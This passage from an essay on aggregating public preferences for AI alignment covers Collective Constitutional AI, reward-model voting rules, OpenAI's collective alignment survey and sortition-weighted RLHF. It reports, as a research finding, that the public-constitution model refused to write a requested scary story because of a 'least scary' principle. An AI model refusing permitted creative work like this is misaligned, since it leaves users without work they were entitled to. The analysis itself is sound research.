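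Chooi and colleagues propose choosing from the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group that makes up a share *s* of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 1 − *s* of the possible statements to it. The core is the set of statements that no group can block. A 10% minority could block the insult, because its members would need to prefer more than 90% of the statements to it, and they prefer 99%. Because the number of possible statements is very large, Chooi and colleagues measure shares of them by how likely a language model is to write each one. Whoever chooses the language model therefore influences which statements a group can block, and Chooi and colleagues accept that the choice has to be broadly acceptable to the participants.

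In tests on simulated preferences, the Schulze rule sometimes chose statements that were far from the core. Asking a language model to write a common-ground statement directly worked well, but much less well when the model was not properly tuned to the population.

A joint statement can avoid the paradox if it covers all the connected questions, because people then judge complete positions. Suppose the possible statements are the four consistent sets of positions on the car ban, weighted equally, and voters prefer whichever set differs from their own views on fewer propositions. Blocs B and C, 80% of the original city, both prefer rejecting everything to supporting the ban. Rejecting everything carries 25% of the weight, more than the 20% a group of their size needs, so they can block the ban. No group can block any of the other three sets, so the core excludes the ban but doesn't settle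 what the model should say about the reasons.

The statement could also be too vague to answer the question. Nearly all residents might accept that the city should take the health effects of traffic seriously, but a user who asks about the ban would learn nothing from this.

The contradiction comes back if the company runs the procedure separately for each question. Suppose the only possible statements on each question are a plain yes and a plain no, with equal weight. A group can then block an answer if it has more than half of the voters, so the veto core gives the same result as a majority vote. The city would again get the three contradictory majority positions.

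## What happens when the public writes a model's principles?

A company could ask the public for general principles, rather than votes on specific issues such as petrol cars and taxes, and the model would then apply those principles to whatever users ask. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which had set up "Alignment Assemblies" earlier that year to find out how public input could shape AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the result was, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

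### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who were roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot tests without this requirement had produced many junk answers.

The participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Each participant answered "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" to at least 30 statements and could then add new ones. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers were left with 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that could not be met through training, such as "The AI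 should report illegal activity".

Polis then sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement *s* by its *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the levels of agreement in the groups:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. Suppose the larger group has exactly two thirds of the participants.

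| | Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Agreement overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 98% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 |
| Second statement | 80% | 95% | 85% | 0.76 |

The second statement scores higher although fewer people agree with it, because the first has weaker support in the smaller group.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, while the real statements scored 0.64 on average. The researchers matched the number of ideas because they expected training to go more smoothly if the two documents were similar in length and density. Three researchers then merged overlapping statements, leaving 75 principles, and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most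 respectful".

Finally, the team used constitutional training to make two models that differed only in their constitutions. One had the public's 75 principles and the other had Anthropic's 58.

### How the public's model answered

The two models scored within half a point of each other on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test for stereotypes. People who compared the models found no clear difference in helpfulness and rated Anthropic's version slightly more harmless.

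Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers with American opinion surveys and found no measurable shift towards liberals or conservatives. But the public model matched the views of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the public model declining more often to give an opinion. A representative sample of Americans had agreed on its principles, but many of those principles called for impartiality, which apparently made the model slightly less representative of American opinion.

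The public model was more willing to answer questions of fact. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model replied that it had no view. It also answered that dogfights to the death should "absolutely be banned", while the other model declined to advise. The researchers picked prompts they expected the models to answer differently, so these examples don't show how often the models differ.

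Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. One exchange in Huang and colleagues' appendix gives some reason to doubt that it does. When they asked the public model whether it accepted the principle of avoiding information it wasn't confident about, its response expressed agreement but added that withholding information because of low confidence "could limit transparency".

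The public constitution seems to have remained an experiment. Caputo (2026) writes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully built the results of its public consultations into its models, though most of the essay dates from 2024. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 was written by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, not decided by a public vote.

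### One vote per principle

Participants voted on each statement separately, and each saw only a fraction of the list. If Polis had shown the 275 statements at random, about 19 people would have voted on any given pair, and two or three on any given set of three. The votes therefore provide little evidence about whether individual participants were consistent.

Huang and colleagues do not describe any check that the adopted principles were consistent with one another. They looked for duplicates and tried to change the public's wording as little as possible. They acknowledge that they adopted each principle independently of the others, "leaving the question of trade-offs up to the model".

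The high cut-off gives some protection against outright contradictions, for the same reason that a high quota does, though Huang and colleagues don't discuss this. The earlier limit on contradictory majorities applies within each group, so consistent voters' average agreement with a minimal inconsistent set of *k* statements is at most (*k* − 1)/*k*. A statement passes only if the two groups' levels of agreement multiply to at least 0.723, which means they average at least √0.723, or 85%. The whole set can therefore pass only if (*k* − 1)/*k* is at least 0.85, which requires seven or more statements. The procedure could not have adopted a contradictory set of six or fewer if all participants had been consistent and had voted on every statement.

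A drawback of this protection is that the cut-off also removed statements about what to do when values conflict. One rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and another put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers had written both as deliberately controversial examples, and neither had enough support across the two groups.

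Both values entered the constitution anyway. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) has one principle favouring responses that encourage "the common good between humans" and another favouring those that respect "human autonomy". The participants could agree that both matter but not on which matters more. Selecting statements by consensus will tend to have this effect, because almost everybody supports both freedom and the common good when they don't have to choose between them. In a dispute such as the car ban, people disagree mostly about that choice.

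Caputo criticises the process as majoritarian. That is too harsh on how statements were selected, because each one needed the agreement of more than 72% of each group, so the smaller group could block what the larger one wanted. But Caputo is right that the adopted principles then govern the model for everyone, including people who voted against them.

### How far the principles work as premises

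Collective Constitutional AI resembles the premise-based procedure because participants voted on principles and never on a policy. In the car-ban example, however, the two reasons determine the policy. Principles that favour the common good, human autonomy and "facts rather than opinion" do not imply a position on the ban, and a supporter and an opponent could both cite them.

The principles also differ in form from the propositions on an agenda, because most of them tell the model to prefer whichever response is "most" or "least" something. Such instructions are neither true nor false, so they can't strictly contradict each other. Two of them conflict only on requests where they favour different answers. For example, one public principle favours the response most likely to go along with the user's questions "without filter", and another forbids advice on unlawful acts. These conflict if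 the user asks how to forge a signature, but not if the user asks for a bread recipe.

A minor principle sometimes determines how a model responds. When Huang and colleagues asked both models for a very scary story about death, Anthropic's version wrote one and the public model refused. The researchers attribute the refusal to a principle that favours the "least scary" response. The public constitution also includes principles that favour the most helpful and the most creative response, either of which would have supported writing the story, but no participant had voted on which principle should take priority.

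More general wording would leave even more to the model's interpretation. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model on little more than the principle of doing what is good for humanity. The model was fairly harmless, but the researchers saw a "potentially huge problem" because the model had to interpret the phrase, presumably from patterns in its training text. Narrower principles gave them finer control over its behaviour.

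### When principles conflict

Conflicts between principles first arise during training. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) describe in detail their version of the original method, which they followed closely. For each pair of candidate answers, they drew one principle at random and asked a second model which answer fitted it better. If two principles conflict, the one drawn determines which answer is preferred in that training example, and the model learns from a mixture of these preferences.

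The mixture depends on how often the constitution repeats an idea. If ten principles favoured one kind of answer, five favoured another and the rest favoured neither, the first kind would win two thirds of the comparisons that those fifteen decided. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates for this reason, and they note that "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution. Some repetition survived in the public's version, where at least four principles favour impartiality or objectivity in different words and only one mentions the common good. This gives impartiality at least four times the weight of the common good, although nobody voted for that weighting.

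*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, from June 2026, measures how much the method of combining principles matters. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, started from three collections of people's choices between two chatbot answers. A language model proposed principles that might explain the choices, and the team tested how well those principles predicted choices it had held back. It combined the same principles in several ways:

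- A *judge model* reads the whole list and picks an answer.
- Under a *majority vote*, a model checks each principle separately, and the answer that more principles favour wins.
- Under a *priority vote*, the most accurate principle that applies to the case decides alone.
- A *decision tree* asks what particular principles favour, one after another, in an order learned from earlier choices.

The table shows how often two methods picked the same answer, averaged over 18 combinations of data and models. For the last column, the team filtered out weak principles and rewrote vague ones. Two methods picking answers at random would agree 50% of the time.

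| Methods compared | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Judge model and priority vote | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Judge model and decision tree | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Majority vote and priority vote | 83.4% | 85.7% |

With the original principles, the judge model and the majority vote disagreed in more than a quarter of cases. The judge model predicted people's choices more accurately than the majority vote did (64.5% against 60.7%). Refining the principles nearly eliminated this difference, so Clifford and colleagues suspect that the judge model fills gaps in the list with its own preferences. They conclude that a constitution is not a complete rule for making decisions, and that researchers should evaluate it together with whatever applies it.

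The choice of model also affects how principles are applied. When two different models agreed that a principle applied to a case, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model that repeated the task gave the same answer about 80% of the time. Two companies could therefore adopt the same public constitution and end up with models that have different default positions.

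These figures are only a rough guide to a constitution like the public's. Nobody had voted on the principles, and most of the choices had nothing to do with politics. Public principles could do better if people wrote them carefully. They could also do worse, because values conflict more often in political questions than in requests for recipes.

A majority vote among principles can also produce the original paradox, with principles in place of voters. Suppose the car-ban city has a law that bans anything seriously harmful to health, and that the fumes are below the legal threshold for serious harm. A model might then apply three of the public's principles as follows.

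| Principle | Serious harm | Enough reason | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be least likely to cause harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Respect human autonomy | Yes | No | No |
| Be as law-abiding as possible | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row except the last is consistent. Ranking the principles in a fixed order would avoid the inconsistency whenever the top principle applied to all three questions. That principle would be a dictator in the sense of Arrow's theorem, though a dictatorial principle is much easier to accept than a dictatorial voter. But somebody has to choose the order, and the 2023 participants rejected both statements that would have ranked liberty against the common good.

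### Learning principles from people's reasons

Clifford and colleagues studied principles that were guesses about why people had preferred one answer to another. In January 2026, Bell and colleagues instead used the reasons people had given. In one of their examples, a user complains of having "a flurk in my glooben", and two answers politely ask for an explanation. People wrote that the second answer was more open, while the first seemed "a little snarky" for telling the user to use English. An observer might have guessed that they preferred the second because it was more detailed.

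A language model turned such reasons into principles. It also broke up statements about how AI should behave that people had written in another survey. The team grouped similar principles, summarised each group and selected five principles from each source. The team then compared the resulting ten-principle constitution with ten principles inferred from people's choices alone.

Fifty-one people read both constitutions, and 41 said they would personally prefer the one based on reasons. They also rated *coherence*, which the survey defined as whether the principles could exist together without contradictions. Twenty-five people rated the constitution based on reasons higher, 9 rated the other higher and 16 rated them equal. Excluding ties, 74% rated the constitution based on reasons higher.

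This survey records people's impressions and doesn't test whether the principles conflict. The less popular constitution largely repeats one idea in phrases such as "a detailed, well-explained answer" and "detailed informative content", so its principles could hardly conflict. The more popular constitution favors natural expression over rigid structure, but also "clear, detailed, and step-by-step instructions". It also requires the model both to imitate whatever character the user specifies and to be impartial. People may have rated it more coherent because they liked it more in general.

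In the same study, a second group of 50 people rated principles from the two constitutions individually, and their ratings of the two sets were almost the same. The first group, who saw the complete lists, had a strong preference. Part of the contrast may come from the format, since only the first group compared the constitutions side by side. But it suggests that approval of separate principles is a poor guide to approval of the whole. Bell and colleagues say that the people affected should discuss and ratify a constitution before a company uses it. A vote on the complete list would at least let people object to a combination of principles, but it wouldn't settle how the model should resolve conflicts between them.

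### What courts do with vague principles

Courts also have to apply general principles to cases that nobody foresaw. Caputo compares AI models to judges and draws on three legal philosophers. H. L. A. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers some things and not others, and judges settle the doubtful cases one by one. Ronald Dworkin thought a judge should find an interpretation that fits earlier decisions. If several fit, the judge should choose the one that shows the law in the best moral light. Cass Sunstein puts more weight on analogies between cases. He points out that people can often agree on an outcome without agreeing on the deeper reason, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement".

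Caputo proposes two additions to AI constitutions. The first is higher-order principles for resolving conflicts between the others. Dworkin's example is that judges should generally respect majority opinion, but much less so when constitutional rights are at stake. The second is a set of decided cases attached to the principles. A model would generate situations that test a principle, members of the public would say how it applies, and their answers would serve as precedents. If participants who had chosen different principles agreed on the outcome of a case, the model would have guidance even though they disagreed about the reasons.

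Precedents would make vague words more specific. If a principle of autonomy came with 50 decided cases about traffic, smoking and seat belts, a model would have much more guidance on the car ban than it gets from the word "autonomy" alone. Requiring new decisions to fit earlier ones is also a kind of consistency check, which Collective Constitutional AI lacked.

But agreeing on outcomes without agreeing on reasons is close to the conclusion-based procedure, and it has the same weakness. If 80% of the public decided against the city's car ban, the precedent would settle that case without showing whether people thought the harm was slight or put freedom first. The answer to a proposed ban on wood stoves might depend on which it was. Sunstein concedes that any two cases are alike in countless ways and that analogy alone can't determine which of them matter. The model would have to choose, and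 the results of Clifford and colleagues suggest that different models would often choose differently.

The higher-order principles also need a source. When the public disagrees about liberty and the common good, requiring consensus produces no principle for ranking them, and a simple majority vote imposes one group's ranking on the other. Judges disagree about this too, but a court publishes its reasons, and a higher court can overturn its decision. When a model weighs autonomy against health in a private conversation, it sets no precedent, and no other body reviews the result.

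## What happens when the public ranks a model's answers?

A company can leave less to interpretation by asking people to judge a model's answers instead of its principles, as in RLHF. This method resembles the conclusion-based procedure, because someone who picks an answer that opposes the car ban doesn't have to say why.

### What the reward model adds up

The reward model gives every answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The usual way to fit the scores, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a person preferring *y* to another answer *z* depends only on the difference between their scores:

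P(*y* preferred to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%.

Halpern and colleagues explain what this method does when people disagree. They consider an ideal case with a single prompt, in which the company knows exactly what share of the population prefers each answer in every pair, and can give each answer any score. The fitted scores then rank the answers by *Borda score*, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to another candidate answer picked at random. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed this way of ranking candidates for elections in the 18th century.

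When the fit is as good as possible, changing one answer's reward cannot improve the fit. This happens only when the answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. An answer's average predicted win rate rises with its reward, so of any two answers, the one with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

Suppose the prompt is "Should the city ban petrol cars?" and there are three candidate answers: one for the ban, one against it, and a balanced one that gives both sides. 55% of the city's voters rank the answer against the ban first and the balanced one second. Another 25% rank the balanced answer first and the one against the ban second. The remaining 20%, who want the ban, also rank the balanced answer first, but they rank the answer against the ban last.

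| Answer | Preferred to the other two by | Borda score | Fitted reward | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the ban | 55% (balanced), 80% (for) | 67.5% | 2.11 | 2 |
| Balanced | 45% (against), 100% (for) | 72.5% | 2.28 | 1 |
| For the ban | 20% (against), 0% (balanced) | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The balanced answer gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last, although a majority prefers the answer against the ban. The reward model's scores imply that 54% of people prefer the balanced answer to the one against the ban, but only 45% do.

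Many companies first simplify the data by recording only which answer in each pair the majority preferred, not the margin. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the method into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many of these head-to-head votes they win. The answer against the ban wins both of its votes and comes first. A data-cleaning decision can therefore determine whether the model takes a side on the ban.

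The list of candidates also affects the result. Suppose a language model had written four versions of the balanced answer, and people were evenly split between any two of them. The answer against the ban would have a Borda score of 60% and each balanced version would have 59%, so adding copies of the most widely acceptable answer would have made it lose. The winner under the Copeland rule would not change. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common, because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same few answers.

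The last stage of training can magnify small differences in reward. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how strongly the company trains towards high rewards. If the balanced answer and the answer against the ban start out equally likely, the balanced one ends up 1.2 times as likely as the other with *β* = 1 and about 5.5 times as likely with *β* = 10.

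### Linked questions

Halpern and colleagues' theorem is about the answers to one prompt. What it means for several linked prompts is an inference from the theorem and not part of their survey, but it takes only one more step. The quantity that the company minimises when it fits the rewards is a sum with a separate term for each prompt:

*L*(*r*) = *w*₁*L*₁(*r*) + *w*₂*L*₂(*r*) + … + *w*ₘ*L*ₘ(*r*),

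where *w*ᵢ is how often prompt *i* comes up in the data. If every answer to every prompt can have any score, the company gets the lowest total by minimising each term separately. Comparisons of answers about the fumes then have no effect on the rewards for answers about the ban. This is the independence requirement, applied to prompts.

Suppose the three car-ban propositions are three prompts, each with a plain yes and a plain no as candidates, and people prefer the answer they agree with. With only two candidates, an answer's Borda score is its share of the vote, and the Copeland winner is the majority's choice. The reward model scores "yes" above "no" by 0.62 points on the harm and by 0.20 on whether serious harm is enough reason for a ban, but it scores "no" above "yes" by 1.39 on the ban itself. These are the same contradictory positions that the majority held. The ideal version of RLHF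 meets List and Pettit's first three requirements here, so it cannot always meet the fourth, a complete and consistent result.

The Borda rule violates Arrow's condition on pairs because an answer's rank depends on which other answers are on the list, as the four balanced answers showed. This doesn't help with the car ban, because the contradiction there is between answers to different questions, and the rule only makes an answer's rank depend on other answers to the same question.

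A company could write prompts that cover all the linked questions at once. Suppose people rank four long answers, one for each consistent set of positions on the car ban, and prefer those that differ from their own views on fewer propositions.

| The answer accepts | Borda score |
|---|---|
| Serious harm, enough reason and the ban | 33% |
| Serious harm only | 61% |
| Enough reason only | 53% |
| None of the three | 53% |

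The Borda and Copeland rules both select bloc B's views, as the distance-based rule did. But a user might ask only whether serious harm would be enough reason for a ban. If the company trains the model on that prompt separately, the model will answer yes, because 55% of voters do, and will answer no when a user asks for the whole argument.

If balanced answers win on every prompt, the model takes no positions that could contradict each other, just as when it stays silent. Contradictions can arise when plain answers win on several linked prompts. A real reward model is a neural network, so it carries over some of what it learns from one prompt to another, but the standard training objective has no term for consistency between answers.

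### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that used rankings to revise the company's written rules. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people could reasonably disagree about the best response. Every prompt came with four answers, three written to reflect different opinions about how to respond and one from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their choices.

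The researchers then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how closely the public agrees with the Model Spec. OpenAI accepts that the document leaves a lot open, and that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affects how it reads the rules. A model trained to give answers that people like may well interpret a vague rule the way people would want.

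The team developed proposed changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested new wording, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported it. In the other, a model found patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals.

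One change the company adopted concerns political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text, in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. The model should therefore write a speech in favour of any candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

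LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt two other requests. Many participants wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because it could allow individual targeting on a large scale. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed pending more research and product work. Allowing tailored messages would have required a new policy, while the adopted change clarified an existing one. The rule against tailored messages also has the highest level of authority in the Model Spec, and OpenAI had said that public input was less likely to change rules at higher levels.

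A good argument for the refusal on tailored messages is that a person who ranks four drafts of one letter doesn't see the effect of sending a million. OpenAI lists as a limitation that participants judged behaviours "in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles", and gives the example of judging erotica without considering children's safety. Someone could want tailored letters in one prompt and object to mass manipulation in another, and the rankings would not show which view they would give up if they had to choose.

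OpenAI's reviewers decided what to do when the public's wishes conflicted with one another or with the company's safety concerns. Their role was much like that of the official in List and Pettit's proposal who steps in when votes conflict, but participants had no way to appeal. The researchers did not ask participants about the final wording. The adopted change affects which political texts the model will write on request, but not its default position on any policy.

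### Criteria for a good answer

The same study also collected criteria for judging answers, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published in *CoVal* in January 2026. Participants ranked the answers to a prompt, then rated possible criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. The team removed unusable material, which left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

Some of the criteria conflict. For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is that the answer should give arguments for and against, and another is that it should take a clear, one-sided position. Participants on average rated the second criterion negatively. Because of these conflicts, the team also made a shorter version of the data that keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt and aims to select compatible ones.

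This is a kind of consistency check, which the rankings lacked. But it applies only within one prompt, so the criteria for an answer about taxes don't have to be compatible with those for an answer about borrowing. Hitzig and colleagues also acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the group's dominant views, so the criteria became compatible partly because minority opinions were dropped.

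To test the criteria, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores on the criteria, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The team also made a combined ranking by averaging the positions each answer received, which is equivalent to the Borda rule. The criteria matched this ranking on about three quarters of the pairs, a higher rate than for individual participants, as one would expect when people disagree.

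### Making the vote explicit

OpenAI used the rankings to revise a document. Conitzer and colleagues propose using them to train a model, with a voting rule that the company chooses openly. In ordinary RLHF, the answers to a given prompt may have only one judge. In their proposal, a jury ranks the answers, the voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result.

In another version, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any answer. The company then combines the predicted ratings of a simulated population that resembles the real one.

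They also suggest *simulated collective decisions*, in which the simulated population votes on candidate answers and the winner becomes a training example. The vote could even take place each time a user sends a prompt. It could have several winners, which the model would present as a list of typical answers.

The choice of voting rule can make a large difference. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options.

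| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda rule selects C. *Instant runoff*, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place rankings, eliminates C and then selects A. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. *Ranked pairs* drops the narrowest of these majorities, the one for A over B, and selects B. The Copeland rule produces a tie because each option wins one of these comparisons. A company that trains a reward model in the usual way has effectively chosen something close to the Borda rule without comparing it with the other rules.

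Conitzer and colleagues identify inconsistent behaviour as a risk and note that social choice theory has tools for preventing it. But their procedures handle one prompt at a time, so they don't guarantee consistency across prompts. Even a perfect simulation of the car-ban city would return the same three contradictory majorities, because those are the actual majorities among its residents.

Another of their suggestions is to have respondents justify each ranking by rating how well the answers satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to rate answers on each principle and to combine the ratings. Knowing more about why people preferred an answer could help a company find conflicts. But if the system follows the majority of principles on each prompt separately, it can produce the same contradiction as a majority of voters.

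### Choosing who ranks the answers

The people who compare answers for AI companies are rarely a representative sample. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, correct for this with *sortition*, which means choosing a panel by lottery, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies. They used comparisons from PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographic details, and set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The lottery chose among panels that met these quotas, with the odds set so that the rater least likely to be selected had as high a chance as possible.

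They used the lottery in two ways. A *hard panel* is one panel drawn by the lottery, and the model learns only from its members. A *soft panel* keeps everyone's comparisons but weights each person by their chance of being drawn. They compared both methods with training on the full collection and with training on a sample of US raters that PRISM's creators had selected.

| Training data | People | Comparisons |
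|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 (weighted) | 57,750 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 |

For the test, GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles in the public constitution from Collective Constitutional AI. It also ranked the models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times. The hard panel's model came first, followed by those trained on the US sample, the soft panel and the full collection. The original model, without any of this training, came last. The order was the same for models of three sizes. With the largest, the hard panel's model beat the one trained on the full collection in 61.8% of comparisons, and the soft panel's model beat it in 52.0%.

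These results suggest that who does the ranking matters, but they are weaker evidence for the lottery itself. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training objective is the average of the objectives of all the hard panels the lottery could draw. Better representation alone therefore doesn't easily explain why one hard panel did so much better than the soft one. That panel may have been a lucky draw. Repetition may also have played a part. Every model got the same number of training steps, so the hard panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times on average, and the full collection's model only twice. However, the models finished in the same order when the team shortened training for the two with smaller datasets. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States, although the quotas and the constitution were American.

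Sortition changes whose opinions count, but it doesn't make their combined opinions consistent. A perfectly representative panel from the car-ban city would contradict itself just as the whole city does. The test also didn't check for such contradictions, because it scored answers against one principle at a time.

### Combining opinions and combining considerations

All these methods combine the opinions of different people. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) call this *social aggregation* and distinguish it from *moral aggregation*, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision. Even a person deciding alone has to do moral aggregation.

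In one example, a system has to decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Three facts about the picture count for or against each option.

| Fact | Remove the post | Keep the post |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | For | Against |
| It is in the public domain | Neutral | For |
| It is a historical document | Against | For |

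Two considerations favour keeping the post and one favours removing it. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour to be permissible, only keeping the post is permissible. If a single consideration against an option is enough to exclude it, neither option is permissible. The considerations are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how the system combines them. When it is unclear which moral theory is right, the system may also have to weigh several theories by how plausible each one is.

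Baum and Slavkovik argue that a company would still be making moral decisions if it let the public vote on the post, because it would have to decide who votes, how to measure their opinions and how to combine them. They conclude that social aggregation cannot replace moral aggregation and only moves it, often to where it is harder to see. They present this as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, who nevertheless also treat who gives feedback, and how to combine it, as questions that companies have to answer.

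The car ban supports Baum and Slavkovik's conclusion. Each voter has already weighed health against freedom, since blocs A and C put health first and bloc B puts freedom first. But the three majorities are incompatible, so the company has to weigh the two again. Reversing the vote on "enough reason" puts freedom first, and reversing the vote on the ban puts health first. The company can avoid this choice by reversing the vote on the harm, but only by rejecting what 65% of voters believe about the fumes. A company that simply trains on the comparisons never makes this choice openly. The model may still favour one side when a user asks it to explain its view of the ban, even though the votes didn't settle which side it should favour.

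## Does training a single model remove the contradictions?

Training might lead the model to put either health or freedom first, even though the votes on the car ban don't determine which. A single neural network produces all of the model's answers, whereas a table of survey results keeps each majority separate. The network has learned from many texts in which people draw conclusions from reasons. Even if the company trains the model to accept both reasons and reject the ban, the model might develop one coherent outlook, because that may be easier to learn than a list of exceptions.

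Some evidence supports this hope. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. A single number per case, representing how strongly the model believed that the patient was ill, predicted the most capable models' answers well and weaker models' answers much less well.

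But all 16 prompts concerned the same unknown fact. The car-ban example has three different propositions, and a model could answer each the same way every time and still contradict itself.

### A society of artificial authors

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) proposed that language models contradict themselves partly for the same reason that groups do. If a model judges each claim by how often its training texts assert it, it is in effect counting votes on each claim separately. It can then pick up inconsistent beliefs from authors who are each consistent.

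To test this, they invented a language with 200 names and two relations, which they suggest reading as "taller than" and "shorter than" among tennis players. Its smallest interesting contradictions have three members. For example, "Ann is taller than Bea", "Bea is taller than Cleo" and "Cleo is taller than Ann" form a cycle like the one in Condorcet's paradox.

They then simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked some of the players by height, so every author's beliefs were consistent. In most of the societies, the authors agreed in advance about some of the players. In half of them, authors could write only about pairs that were fairly close in their own ranking. Each society produced 101,000 short texts, written in equal shares by its authors. The texts stated only what their authors believed and included simple arguments from two comparisons to a third.

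For each society, Betz and Richardson trained a small model only on that society's texts. They measured each model's position by hiding the relation between two names and recording the probability the model gave to "taller". They compared this with the share of authors who held that view, counting each author with nothing to say as half a vote. The two figures were close when most authors had a view they could express, and further apart when many did not.

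Inconsistency was measured on sets of three statements that cannot all be true. A set counted as a violation if the model's two lowest degrees of belief added up to more than 100%. For example, beliefs of 40%, 50% and 80% pass, while 50%, 70% and 80% fail by 20 points. Some models failed on as many as one in five sets. Models failed more often when the authors' combined votes did too, with a correlation of 0.54.

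Each of the 120 models was a single network that answered every question, so using one network is not enough to remove contradictions. The evidence that vote counting causes them is weaker. With a correlation of 0.54, differences between the societies' votes account for less than a third of the differences between the models. Betz and Richardson attribute the inconsistency to vote counting partly "for lack of an alternative explanation". The test is also strict. A model whose degrees of belief in three statements are 40%, 70% and 80% fails it, even though the model rates the first statement as more likely false than true.

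### Letting the model work out the consequences

Betz and Richardson then tried to repair the models with a procedure based on *reflective equilibrium*. This is an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which people adjust their beliefs to one another, a few at a time, until they fit together. Each model went through 600 rounds of the following steps:

1. A program picks 200 statements that the model strongly believes.
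2. The model writes five texts starting from each statement. These tend to draw conclusions, as the authors' texts did.
3. The program keeps sentences from the longer texts that the model itself rates as most probable.
4. The model trains on those sentences.

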